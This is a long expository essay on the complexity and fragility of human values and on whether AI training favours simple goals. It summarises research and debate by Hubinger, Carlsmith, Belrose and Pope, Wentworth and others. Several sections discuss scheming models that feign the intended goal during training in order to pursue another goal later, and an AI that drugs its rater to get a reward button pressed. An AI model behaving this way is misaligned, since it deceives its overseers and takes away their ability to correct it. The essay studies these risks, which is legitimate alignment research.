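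The strength of the bias matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In the strongly biased network, the probability of each function fell about as fast as the number of functions grew as complexity increased, so random weights were about equally likely to produce any level of complexity. In the weakly biased network, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions outnumbered them so heavily that the network nearly always produced a complex one. A simple objective could similarly be much more likely than any single alternative but less likely than all the alternatives combined.

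The strongly biased network also made the mistake in the paperclip example, on a small scale. After training on 64 inputs, the function it learned most often was usually simpler than the correct one. With more examples, the learned functions came closer to the correct complexity. Mingard and colleagues found similar patterns with handwritten digits and small photographs, although those networks were too large for the full calculation.

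Language models may acquire another simplicity bias from learning to predict text. Elmoznino and colleagues show that a model trained to predict the next item in a sequence is in effect learning to compress the sequence, because an item takes more bits to encode when the model gave it a lower probability. To keep the total low across many tasks, the model has to infer each task's rule from the first few items, which is easier when the rule is simple. They tested this on small artificial tasks, including fitting straight lines and playing the code-breaking game Mastermind, and the models sometimes inferred rules that were too simple for the data.

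None of these networks had to acquire a goal, and a bias towards simple functions does not necessarily favour simple goals. AlphaZero's reward function is very short, but a file compressor could not shorten a list of its moves by much. A network that plans carefully to make as many paperclips as possible might therefore count as complex on the measure these experiments used. Mingard and colleagues also think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the training method adds to the bias already present in random weights, and these added biases might favour different goals.

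### Three models that behave the same

A goal is only one part of an AI, so an argument about which goal training favours has to compare whole models. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger (2022) compares three models that would all perform well in training. The first has internalised a full copy of the intended goal. The second has a pointer to the intended goal, so it pursues whatever its world model represents that goal to be. The third has some other long-term goal. It understands that it is in training and pretends to share the intended goal so that it can pursue its own later.

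*Does SGD produce deceptive alignment* illustrates these models with an analogy it credits to Buck Shlegeris. Suppose God wants people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he already wants what God wants. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do what it says. Blaise Pascal, who argued that believing in God is a good bet, follows it for what he expects to get in return. Robustly pointing to the Bible is difficult, so there are few Luthers, but anyone who shares Pascal's beliefs about God could become another Pascal.

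In Hubinger's simplified analysis, a model's complexity is roughly the sum of three parts:

K(world model) + K(planning procedure) + K(goal)

He assumes that only the goal differs between the models. The internalised goal has a complexity of about K(V), if the model stores human values a second time, separately from its world model W. The pointer has a complexity of K(V|W). The pretending model's goal has a complexity of K(X|W), where X can be any goal that gives the model a reason to pretend. Training can use the simplest such goal, and human values are unlikely to be simpler than all of them. *Distillation of How likely is deceptive alignment* summarises the conclusion as "pretending models are simpler than genuinely aligned ones but slower, since they use more computation".

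A model that only pretends to have the intended goal must also find that goal in its world model to imitate it. If it needs a stored pointer to do this, its description is no shorter than that of a model that simply pursues what the pointer refers to. Its description is shorter only if it can work out what its trainers want by reasoning, which takes time but adds few bits.

This argument is more worrying than the one about the stationery factory because extra examples no longer help. An AI that cares only about paperclips but understands its situation will decline to run the exhausting extra shift, because it expects the developers would change its goal if it did. Its goal and human values then lead to the same behaviour in every training example, so the examples can't make up for even a one-bit difference in complexity.

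### How much simpler could the other goal be?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) examines this argument in detail in *Scheming AIs*. He uses "schemer" for a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later. He thinks that people who discuss the simplicity of schemers often don't make clear what they mean by simplicity.

Hubinger measures the complexity of a model's algorithm by the length of the program that would result from rewriting it in an ordinary programming language. This measure is close to Kolmogorov complexity and likewise depends on the choice of language. Carlsmith often prefers to count the parameters the network uses for the algorithm. Parameters are a resource available to training, and a goal that uses fewer of them leaves more for tasks that earn reward.

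Carlsmith warns against a third usage, in which "simple" just means "likely". If half the people in a town are men, learning that a murderer is a man takes one bit, and learning that he is a man with brown hair and a dog takes more. In this sense, simpler hypotheses are more likely by definition, so simplicity can't explain why they are likely. He suspects that the theoretical bound on random networks has this problem, because one can always design a code that gives short descriptions to whatever a network is likely to produce. He finds the measurements more informative, since Lempel-Ziv complexity doesn't depend on the network.

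He then estimates how many parameters a schemer could save. If a model with a trillion parameters uses 1 percent of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most a million parameters on average. A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would save at most 999,999, or about a millionth of the model.

But a schemer needs the concept of honesty anyway, to understand what its trainers want. It can save only on the parameters used to turn a concept into a goal. Carlsmith gives the example of pleasure and wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent than pleasure, but it isn't obvious that making it a goal takes more parameters once the model has the concept. Even if the world model contained 2^50 concepts, 50 bits would be enough to give each one a different label. At one parameter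 per bit, the schemer would save about 50 parameters at most, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

Whether 50 bits is a small saving depends on why training favours simplicity. If simple goals help by freeing up parameters for other work, 50 out of a trillion hardly matters. But if each extra bit halves the volume of weights that produce a model, as in the prior of 2^(−K), saving 50 bits multiplies that volume by about 10^15, however large the rest of the model is. A stronger reason to discount the saving is that other differences between the models may outweigh it. A schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal and watch for chances to stop behaving well. If the machinery for this takes more than 50 extra bits, the schemer is no longer the simpler model. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantages of this extra reasoning substantially outweigh the benefit of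 a simpler goal.

Carlsmith notes that under a very strong simplicity bias, training a model to collect gold coins might produce a schemer whose goal is to maximise hydrogen, if that were the simplest long-term goal in its world model. He finds this implausible and expects goals to depend more on what appeared in training. Goals that come up often in training might also be simpler for the model to adopt, but that would favour the intended goal too, because it comes up all the time.

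We also have less reason to expect a simplicity bias in goals than in beliefs. Simple theories are more often true, so a learner that prefers them makes better predictions. But unless there are objective facts about what is worth pursuing, no goal is the true one, so a learner gains no accuracy by preferring a simple one.

### Counting possible goals

Carlsmith gives more weight to the variety of goals that could lead to scheming than to their simplicity. Many goals would give a model a reason to perform well in training, while the goals of a well-behaved model that isn't scheming have to be fairly specific. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the general form of such arguments, which is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, an X is much more likely.

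Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything useful. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that get those 992 right is

19,999^99,999,008

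Almost all the ways of fitting the network's 992 training answers get nearly every other problem wrong. Going by their number alone, we would expect the network to have only memorised those answers, but it learned to solve problems it hadn't seen. Networks can fit their training data and fail elsewhere, so an inability to do so doesn't explain this result. When researchers rewarded networks for doing badly on other data, they found many that did, often with weights close to those of networks that work well.

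Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that one should treat all possibilities as equally likely unless there is a reason to favour some. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. A die lands on each of its six faces equally often because people design dice to do so. If one instead counted every position in which a die could come to rest, the rule would imply that dice often balance on a corner.

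The replies mostly accept the point about functions but deny that it affects the argument about goals. Hubinger and others answered that one should count settings of the weights, or programs, and that simple functions have more of these. Steven Byrnes called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin". For example, if a model's description has room for 100 bits, a specification that uses 40 of them leaves 60 free, so 2^60 descriptions contain it. A specification that uses 45 bits leaves 55 free, so 2^55 descriptions contain it, which is 32 times fewer. Counting descriptions therefore correctly favours the simple rule for addition over a table of mostly wrong answers.

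Byrnes thinks this kind of counting still predicts bad goals, because "The goal is" is a shorter specification than "The goal is helpfulness". Whatever bits came after the shorter one would supply the goal, and few of the possible endings would be helpfulness. This is a fair reply to the example of addition, but it relies on the model having a separate place for a goal that random contents could fill.

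Belrose and Pope doubt that trained networks work that way. They think a network learns many habits, each triggered by different situations, and that "goal" is a word people use to summarise the resulting behaviour. They add that a planner which can switch to any goal has to store information that is useless for its current one, so training should favour more specialised designs. If they are right, Hubinger's sum has no separate term for the goal, and the length of the goal's description is a weak predictor of which model training will find.

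They also think the known biases of neural networks count against scheming. Networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues indicate that it could escape. In a comment on the essay, Belrose wrote that she would be "shocked" if networks' bias towards simple functions had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. The experiments with seven inputs are some evidence against her view, because the common functions also had short descriptions, but this evidence only covers functions small enough to list in full.

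In a 2023 experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The AI learned to go right, even when the coin was somewhere else. When the researchers moved the coin in just a couple of percent of the training episodes, the AI learned to get the coin, although countless strange rules would also have fitted those episodes. We would expect this result if the strange rules are longer, and if a few distinguishing examples are enough to outweigh a small difference in simplicity.

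Byrnes replied that an AI like this one could never have schemed, because it didn't know it was in training, so a bad goal led to bad behaviour, which the training could correct. He argued that if an AI does know, almost any goal is compatible with good behaviour during training. But he agreed that counting arguments provide negligible evidence for disaster if there are other reasons to rule out scheming. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether training will produce an AI that schemes. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent if developers use standard methods to train a somewhat better-than-human AI that pursues goals coherently and understands its situation. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

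Scheming can be a problem even if human values are simple. If developers wanted an AI that only made paperclips, it could still end up wanting staples and make paperclips until nobody could stop it. Complexity matters more for an AI like the one in the video game, which acts on whatever goal it has. Such an AI is more likely to learn something simpler than what its developers want, but they can correct it with examples if they think of the situations in which the two goals differ.

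## If a model already understands human values, does their complexity still matter?

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a parable Yudkowsky published in 2007, a device grants wishes literally. Someone whose mother is inside a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, and the device throws her out of the building. The wisher also wanted her alive and unhurt, but didn't include that in the wish. Yudkowsky wrote that a finite amount of information would describe all the judgements a person would make about such outcomes, but that the amount needn't be small.

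Anyone can now ask a language model whether the device did a good job, and it will usually give a sensible answer. People disagree about whether this makes the complexity of human values less of a problem.

### Barnett's argument

Arbital uses "value identification" for the problem of distinguishing valuable outcomes from others in a form that an advanced AI can use. A solution would be a function that takes an outcome and returns its value. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, claims that OpenAI's GPT-4 was well on the way to being such a function because it judged outcomes nearly as well as an average person. Developers can also query it and read the answers. Barnett considers this more useful than understanding alone, since an AI that understood human values perfectly might still lie about them or stay silent.

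If Barnett is right, most of the complexity is already stored in the model. The function may take billions of bits, but an instruction to pursue whatever it scores highly can be short, like the label in the example of paperclips and flourishing. He concludes that the complexity of human values shows only that an AI has to learn them, because nobody can write them out by hand.

One reader put the argument as a thought experiment. Suppose that in 2000 somebody had written a 100-line program that specified human values perfectly. People would have concluded that human values are fairly simple. GPT-4 is a far longer program and specifies them imperfectly, but it also encodes knowledge of chemistry, chess and French grammar, so the part used to judge outcomes is presumably much smaller than the whole. Barnett accepted this summary but said he was making no claim about how fragile human values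 are.

Barnett was criticizing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. He grants that its researchers always expected a powerful AI to understand human values, but he thinks they were wrong about how hard it would be to get a usable function out of an AI before AI became dangerous. He quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who said that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted AI would handle language so well so early. In 2010, Yudkowsky had praised a commenter's line that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

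### Getting an AI to care

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to his parable saying he had never argued that a superintelligent AI would find human values hard to understand or predict. He wrote that the parable is about the algorithmic complexity of those values, which matters because it affects how much information has to get into an AI before it has the right goals. When Barnett replied, Yudkowsky said that even a perfect function for scoring outcomes would leave that complexity unchanged. He said such a function might simplify some approaches, but they would still fail because nobody knows how to make an AI pursue any particular goal.

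He also denied that developers can simply connect an AI to a function, because the function has to exist physically, for example as a person who presses a button when things go well. An AI that investigates what controls the button will find that it can get the button pressed by drugging the person or building a robot to press it. Barnett was more optimistic, partly because evaluating an AI's work tends to be easier than doing it, and because developers can supervise with the help of other AI tools that have no goals of their own.

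The button is a real difficulty whatever the person is judging. Someone who pressed it for every paperclip would be just as easy to drug. So Yudkowsky's reply shows that having the function isn't enough, but not that the function's complexity makes the problem worse.

Another participant in the discussion made a similar point with arithmetic. If an AI's goal takes N bits to specify and chance supplies them, the probability of getting a particular goal is about 1 in 2^N. That makes human values hopelessly unlikely, but also any other particular goal of even a few hundred bits. Complexity makes a practical difference when developers have partial control over the goal. If they can fix 90 bits and chance supplies the rest, a 100-bit goal comes out right about once in 1,024 attempts, and a 1,000-bit goal about once in 2^910. The participant doubted that this describes real training, because developers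 already get machines to compute very complex functions. On this view, the hard part is making such a function the AI's goal.

### Beliefs that correct themselves

A defender of MIRI's position argued that complexity still matters because reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences. An AI that reasons badly about economics will probably also reason badly about chemistry, and its failed predictions will reveal the problem. Developers therefore don't have to teach it every fact about the economy, because with good habits of reasoning and some basic knowledge it will work out the rest. They have no such shortcut for teaching it to care about people, because an AI can predict the economy equally well whether or not it cares about anyone. The defender concluded that complexity multiplies the difficulty of instilling the right preferences.

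*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), a post written at the AI company Goodfire, compares two errors an AI could learn in training. Suppose an accident in the training data teaches an AI that answers to problems with logarithms nearly always start with the digit 2. When it later helps to design a bridge, its calculations will contradict each other, and it can trace the error and correct it. Now suppose that its training was meant to make it value niceness, but the people rating it also rewarded flattery, so it came to value seeming nice and making people dependent on it. If it notices this desire, it won't have a failed calculation as evidence that anything is wrong, and it will decide whether to keep the desire by consulting its other desires.

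A critic replied that training can correct preferences too. An AI that has learned never to lie will lose reward if it tells a murderer where his victim is hiding, so it will learn the exception. With enough examples, developers can make the corrections as fine-grained as they like. But as the Goodfire post points out, those corrections come from raters who make mistakes. An AI with exactly the right values would sometimes tell raters things they didn't want to hear, and would score lower than one that flattered them.

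The difference between beliefs and preferences seems real, but whether complexity adds to the difficulty depends on how the AI stores its values. If it learns to care about honesty, friendship, freedom and so on separately, each value can go wrong with nothing to correct it, so a longer list means more uncorrected errors. If it instead has a single goal that points to its concept of what people value, developers have to get only that pointer right. The AI's observations will then correct part of the concept, because an AI that is wrong about what makes people lonely, for example, will make bad predictions about lonely people. But observation can't settle whether a happy life matters if nobody is conscious to live it, so errors of that kind would remain.

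### Why many learners might share the concept

*Alignment By Default* (2020), by John Wentworth, describes how an AI might acquire such a pointer without anyone planning it. Wentworth starts with a model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. The model contains all the information about what they value, but nobody could say where. In the same kind of model of a forest, the trees would be just as hard to find. But trained neural networks often represent trees in a way that is easy to find, such as in the activity of one or a few neurons.

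His explanation is that a concept like "tree" summarises the information about one part of the world that is relevant to things far away. The exact position of each cell in an oak makes no predictable difference a mile away, because random disturbances mask its effect. The oak's species and size may still matter there, so a system with limited memory predicts better if it keeps those and drops the cell positions. Systems with quite different designs should therefore arrive at the same natural abstractions. By contrast, hardly anyone uses the concept "head or thumb but no other body part", an example from one reviewer of the post.

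Teaching a concept is easier when the learner already has it. The reviewer imagines someone who speaks no English pointing at two power outlets in turn. Two examples are enough to convey "power outlets", even though they also fit "places that one should avoid touching with a screwdriver". Another reviewer restates the argument in terms of learning theory, saying that if human values have a short description relative to whatever generates an AI's observations, plentiful unlabelled data can reduce the number of labelled examples the AI needs, though never to zero.

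The labels are a further problem, because they come from a proxy such as people's ratings. An AI that fits the ratings perfectly has learned what raters reward, including flattery. Wentworth suggests that poor data might help. If the ratings are noisy enough, an AI that already has a concept of human values may use that concept to predict the ratings and never learn that a model of the raters would predict them slightly better.

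Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model of the raters takes 100 more bits to describe than a pointer to human values, and that the two disagree about one example in 1,000. If a tenth of the ratings are wrong at random, each disagreement provides an average of about 2.5 bits of evidence for the model of the raters, so the AI switches to that model after about 40,000 examples. If 40 percent are wrong, each disagreement provides only about 0.12 bits, and the AI switches after about 850,000 examples. The AI would pursue human values until the switch, so training it on enough additional data of the same kind to cause the switch would make it worse.

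Wentworth says this window may not exist. An AI that has read a lot about people may already have a concept of what raters approve of, and the difference could then be a few bits instead of 100.

He gave about a 70 percent chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would represent human values in a simple form. If they did, he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that an AI would end up pursuing those values in this way. Multiplying the two gives a 7 to 14 percent chance that both happen. His overall estimate was about 10 percent in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

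His later figure of at least 85 percent covers only the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, not the values themselves. He said nearly everyone had missed this distinction, and that values differ more between cultures than the concept of a tree does. So the higher number doesn't make the path more likely to work, because an AI could have the concepts of people and trees without any simple representation of how much each of them matters.

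The reviewer who discussed power outlets doubted even the 10 percent figure. A model trained on language will certainly have a concept of "human values" as people use the phrase, but the reviewer expected an AI that maximised that concept to produce many public displays of virtue and do little to improve the world.

### Is judging easier than doing?

Beren Millidge, in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), argues that judging outcomes is easier to learn than bringing them about, so judgment should hold up better in unfamiliar situations. His main evidence comes from the reward models that developers use to train language models on human preferences. People usually compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. It is often a single extra layer on top of a language model, and it works well without much effort.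 Millidge adds that checking a mathematical proof is easier than finding one, and that young children know what they want long before they can get it.

He also thinks that a system judging outcomes can be cautious, because it loses little by treating an outcome as bad when it isn't sure. But a system trying to achieve something would never make progress if it treated every uncertain step as a failure.

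The small extra layer is good evidence that a language model needs little more information to judge everyday answers. The comparison with proofs is weaker. A reader can check every step of a proof, but someone judging a plan to reorganise a country's hospitals has to predict its effects, which may be as hard as making the plan. The evidence from children is also limited, since they are judging their own desires and have yet to learn other people's.

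Millidge accepts that important problems remain. He doesn't know exactly how developers would instil values in an AI that learns partly by trial and error. He also expects that an AI optimising hard against a weaker reward model could find bad answers that score well. His claim is about recognising good outcomes, so it's compatible with the Goodfire post's argument that an AI won't automatically correct what it wants.

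### How much is left to learn?

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, measured how many separate preferences they could find inside trained models. A model represents each answer as a list of numbers, 2,048 in the smallest model. They took 550,000 pairs of answers, some compared by people and some by GPT models, and subtracted the rejected answer's list from the preferred answer's. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the next most, and so on. Each direction can serve as a reward model that scores an answer by its position along that direction.

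The first direction did about as well on general tests as a reward layer trained in the usual way. Other directions were better for particular qualities. In the smallest model, one direction picked the funnier answer 96 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the trained layer. Most of the good directions among the top 100 were in the first 40.

Luo and colleagues then combined 100 directions to suit a new preference, such as a taste for humour or for scientific rigour, using only five comparisons. They averaged the accuracy over five such preferences:

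| Model | One trained direction | Best set of random directions | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B reward model | 71% | 85% | 90% |
| Llama-3-8B reward model | 84% | 88% | 93% |
| Gemma-2-9B chat model | 75% | 63% | 80% |

The yes-or-no labels on five comparisons carry at most 5 bits, although the answers also give clues about what is being compared. A few bits are enough because the model already represents humour and rigour, and the labels only have to indicate which one the user wants. In the smallest model, random directions gave most of the improvement, so much of it came from having many directions to choose from. Random directions did badly in the chat model, which had no reward training, so the principal components there seem to capture something about preferences.

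*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* cites this result as evidence that human values have few dimensions. But the best direction for reasoning in the smallest model was number 32, which doesn't fit well with the post's suggestion of about 10. The method also can't find a value on which the preferred and rejected answers never differ. For example, a set of chat answers may cover politeness well but never address whether simulated people matter.

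The post's other evidence is *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025), which compares two versions of a language model with 1 billion parameters, one of them tuned to follow instructions. Chaudhury copied internal activity from the tuned version into the original and measured how much more strongly the original then favoured the answers people preferred. Copying just four components of the activity in one layer had almost the same effect as copying all of it. This is weak evidence, because he tested a single pair of models on 80 pairs of answers. He also gives two very different figures, 15 percent and 98.6 percent, for the share of the variation in activity that those four components account for.

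Small training sets can be effective. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025), a model trained on 30,000 carefully selected comparisons beat one trained on the full set of about 60,000 by 2.3 and 3.4 points on two tests of chat ability. But a model may learn a preference quickly because it needs little information to predict which answer people chose. In *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025), a reward model did better when trained on only the first 40 percent of each answer than when trained on full answers. If people mostly choose between answers by how the answers begin, a model can predict their choices without learning much about what they value.

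Larger sets of comparisons still help when the data are good. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, that achieved the best results at the time on seven benchmarks. They were trained on 26 million comparisons, which people and language models together selected from 40 million.

How much a model gains from extra comparisons seems to depend on its size. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a 125-million-parameter model agreed with people's choices 60.4 percent of the time after training on a tenth of the data, 65.6 percent after four tenths, and 64.9 percent after half. *WorldPM* (2025) compared reward models with up to 72 billion parameters. As the training data increased, a 7-billion-parameter model got worse at recognising correct answers to some hard programming and science questions, while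 the largest model improved steadily on tests of this kind. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) found that prediction errors fall steadily as reward models get larger, provided they have enough data.

We would expect this if preferences have a short description given what a large model has learned and a longer one given what a small model has learned. But many of these tests are about correct code or scientific facts, where a larger model's advantage may have nothing to do with values.

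Researchers also can't check a model against people's real preferences, because they have only people's choices. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) avoids this problem by using a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people. Smaller models learn its preferences from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The researchers then select answers using these copies and measure how much the large model's reward rises. A formula based on the square root of a logarithm fitted the results for copies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with different amounts of noise in the labels. The experiment can show how well a small model copies a larger one, but the copy will also lack any human value that the large model lacks.

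### One direction for goodness

Some researchers have found single directions inside language models that control a wide range of behaviour. Moving a model's activity along one of them can make the model more malicious or more sycophantic. Experiments on emergent misalignment also suggest that one or a few directions connect writing insecure code with giving harmful medical advice. A commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* took these findings as evidence that human values are simple, reasoning that if a model needs only one direction to tell good from evil, its understanding of morality must occupy a very small space.

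The reply was the analogy of explaining elephants to an alien. The numbers that make up a direction for "elephant" work only because the rest of the model already contains information about trunks, herds and Africa. Zershaaneh Qureshi makes a similar point in a summary of a podcast about the AI researcher Owain Evans, who has worked on such directions. A direction for "evil" can be used to turn the associated behaviour up or down, but it doesn't explain what the model's concept of evil is.

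The first commenter conceded this but argued that the rest of the model isn't very large either. A model with 8 billion parameters has a decent idea of what is good. At 8 bits per parameter, it fits into 8 gigabytes, most of which must be about other things.

Both commenters' points fit into one inequality. If W is the whole model and V is the model's judgement of what is good, then

K(V) ≤ K(W) + K(V|W) + c

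where c covers the short program that runs the model. For a model of this size, K(W) is at most 64 billion bits. If one direction is enough to read off the judgement, K(V|W) is at most the length of that direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, a direction is a list of 4,096 numbers, or about 65,000 bits at 16 bits each. That is about a millionth of the length of the model, so the existence of the direction is evidence about K(V|W) and says very little about K(V).

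The 8 gigabytes are an upper limit on the complexity of the model's own judgement, but the limit is loose, at more than ten times the size of the human genome. A smaller model has a lower upper limit but worse judgement. The model with 125 million parameters takes up about 250 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and it disagreed with people about a third of the time. An exact description of human values could be longer than any of these files if it includes answers to questions that the models get wrong.

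The same 8 gigabytes also contain whatever the model knows about paperclips, so the file size is an upper limit on the complexity of both objectives and can't show which is more complex. The first commenter suggested measuring what fraction of a model's weights deals with a given concept. That would allow a direct comparison between human values and paperclips, but many weights presumably contribute to both and would have to be divided between them somehow.

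## Does a small error in complex values ruin the outcome?

To illustrate his claim that human values are fragile, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that has every human value except a dislike of boredom. It finds the best possible experience and replays it forever, and he thinks this future would contain almost nothing of value. Fragility here means how quickly the outcome loses value as the objective moves away from the intended one.

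Complexity and fragility can vary independently, as in the earlier examples of the telephone number and the photograph:

| | A small error ruins it | A small error does little harm |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | Telephone number | Thermostat setting |
| Long description | Encrypted archive | Photograph of a face |

Setting a thermostat to 21 degrees instead of 20 leaves a room about as comfortable, but one wrong bit in an encrypted archive can make all of it unreadable.

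How much damage an error does also depends on the format. One wrong bit in an uncompressed picture changes a single pixel, but in a tightly compressed file of the same picture it can scramble everything after it. Description length refers to the most compressed version possible, so it is a poor guide to how much harm an error would do in the form an AI actually uses to store its values. John Wentworth made the related point that two objectives that seem close to a person may be far apart in the terms an AI uses to represent the world, and nobody has a formal definition of the distance that matters.

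### Counting errors

A longer specification does have more places to go wrong. Suppose each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all n bits are right is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000)

If each bit of a specification independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a 1,000-bit specification has a 0.999 probability of containing no errors. For a specification of 10^8 bits, that probability is about 4 in 10^44, and the average number of errors is 100.

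A hundred errors guarantee ruin only if every bit is vital. If some bits can be wrong without much harm, only the vital ones count:

| Vital bits out of 10^8 | Chance that all the vital bits are right |
|---|---|
| All of them | 4 in 10^44 |
| 1,000,000 | 37 percent |
| 10,000 | 99 percent |
| 1,000 | 99.9 percent |

A very complex objective with 1,000 vital bits is therefore as safe from random errors as a simple objective with only 1,000 bits in total.

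Random errors are also easy to fix. Taking a majority vote on each bit across three copies of the specification gets all 10^8 bits right 99.97 percent of the time. But copying doesn't help if the people who wrote the specification misunderstood something, because every copy will contain the same mistake.

### Is 99.9 percent enough?

Roger Dearnaley estimated that an AI needs 10^8 to 10^12 bytes of information to look after people, and he asked how bad it would be if the AI got only 99 or 99.9 percent of it right. He thinks bad parents are about 90 percent accurate, meaning he would agree with roughly nine out of ten sentences in a parenting book written by one. They usually fail because of a few obvious mistakes. A zookeeper who was 90 percent accurate would soon kill the animals, but Dearnaley thinks that at 99 percent or more, the remaining errors only separate a good zookeeper from a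 perfect one.

Dearnaley argues that only a small part of most subjects is essential. Even in an airliner, where many faults can cause a crash, most of the seating, galley and toilets can break without endangering anyone. He finds it hard to believe that human values are an exception, with every part as important as every other. However, he also points out that a tiny error can kill, as when a doctor has memorised 99.99 percent of a medical textbook but believes that a large dose of strychnine cures the common cold.

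The strychnine example shows that the percentage of a specification that is correct isn't enough to predict the outcome. Suppose a specification has a billion bits, of which 1 percent are essential. At 99.9 percent accuracy, a million bits are wrong, and if the errors are spread evenly, 10,000 of them are essential. Dearnaley's argument therefore requires errors to be much rarer among the essential bits than among the rest. That is plausible for medicine and parenting, because teachers warn about fatal mistakes first and repeat those warnings. It is less clear for things people rarely mention because they take them for granted, such as that a happy life requires someone conscious to enjoy it.

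Dearnaley also imagines that humans discover a planet whose intelligent species has died out but left behind its libraries and its internet. He asks whether humans could raise a new generation of these aliens. He gives a less than 10 percent chance that the humans would kill the first children through some mistake about nutrition, and a better than even chance that they would soon be raising the children better than abusive alien parents would. Once the children could talk, they would complain about whatever was wrong.

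This is a good argument that imperfect knowledge is enough when the people in charge listen to complaints and can change what they do, but it doesn't apply to an AI that no longer responds to complaints. Dearnaley notes that unlikely circumstances come up eventually, so more errors become serious the longer they go uncorrected. He also expects more of a subject to be essential when an intelligent opponent is looking for mistakes to exploit. An AI that searches for whatever scores highest on a flawed objective may have much the same effect, because it will tend to find the places where the objective is wrong.

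### Grace's comparison with faces

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, noticed that in all the usual examples of fragility, somebody writes down what people value and leaves something out entirely, such as consciousness. She compared this to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A network that learns from photographs of faces doesn't make that kind of mistake. It may get details slightly wrong, but its faces usually look very much like faces. Grace expects an AI that learned about human flourishing from many examples to be wrong in a similarly mild way.

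Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, listed holes she saw in the argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's survival, and compared learning human values to learning what human faces look like. Nate Soares of MIRI replied to the comparison by asking to be woken when the "allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". A commenter objected that modern image generators don't have this problem, however much computing power they use.

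Soares and the commenter were talking about different tasks. An image generator produces something like a typical face, so a fairly accurate generator makes fairly accurate faces. Soares meant a search for the image that a network scores as most face-like. That search can end on an image that looks nothing like a face if the network mistakenly gives it a high score.

Carlsmith isn't sure which of two tasks is the better test. One is to ask an image generator for the most cat-like image possible, and current generators produce quite reasonable cats. The other is to search for the input that a classifier labels "cat" with the most confidence. He leans towards the second, but he doesn't know how sensible the results would look if somebody could run the same search on a human brain. Grace's comparison is reassuring about an AI that does roughly what a decent person would do. But if an AI looks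 for the highest-scoring future it can reach, the size of its typical error isn't enough to tell us whether the outcome would be good.

### The largest error matters more than the typical one

Suppose an AI gives every possible outcome a score that is within ε of the outcome's true value, and then brings about the outcome with the highest score. The best possible outcome has a score at most ε below its true value, and the AI's choice scores at least as high as that. The choice's own score is at most ε above its true value. So the AI's choice is worse than the best possible outcome by at most

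2ε

If an AI scored outcomes from 0 to 100, was never off by more than 1, and chose the outcome it scored highest, it would achieve at least 98 when 100 was possible. This holds however complex the true values are.

*On the fragility of values* similarly concludes that values are fairly robust once someone has fully spelled them out as a utility function, and that the fragility is in defining them. For example, if an otherwise correct function includes a wrong term worth at most one point, the outcome is at most one point worse.

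But the guarantee requires the error to be small for every outcome the AI could bring about. If a learner has seen only ordinary outcomes, its scores might be off by 1 on all of those and by 90 on an outcome nobody has imagined, and its average error would still be tiny. Leaving out consciousness has the same effect, since this matters only once an AI can build machines that act happy but feel nothing.

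### Leaving out something people care about

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) that, under certain conditions, leaving things people care about out of an AI's objective can make them arbitrarily worse off. In their model, the world has L attributes that people care about, and more of any attribute makes people better off. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The AI is given a proxy objective that covers only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to increase that proxy.

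If the AI settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the AI could still lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy does cover.

A smaller example of the same kind is a town that has 100 hectares for housing and parks. Suppose the town's welfare is the number of hectares of housing multiplied by the number of hectares of parks. The town starts with 20 hectares of housing, and its AI planner cares only about housing:

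| Housing (hectares) | Parks (hectares) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 90 | 10 | 900 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 |

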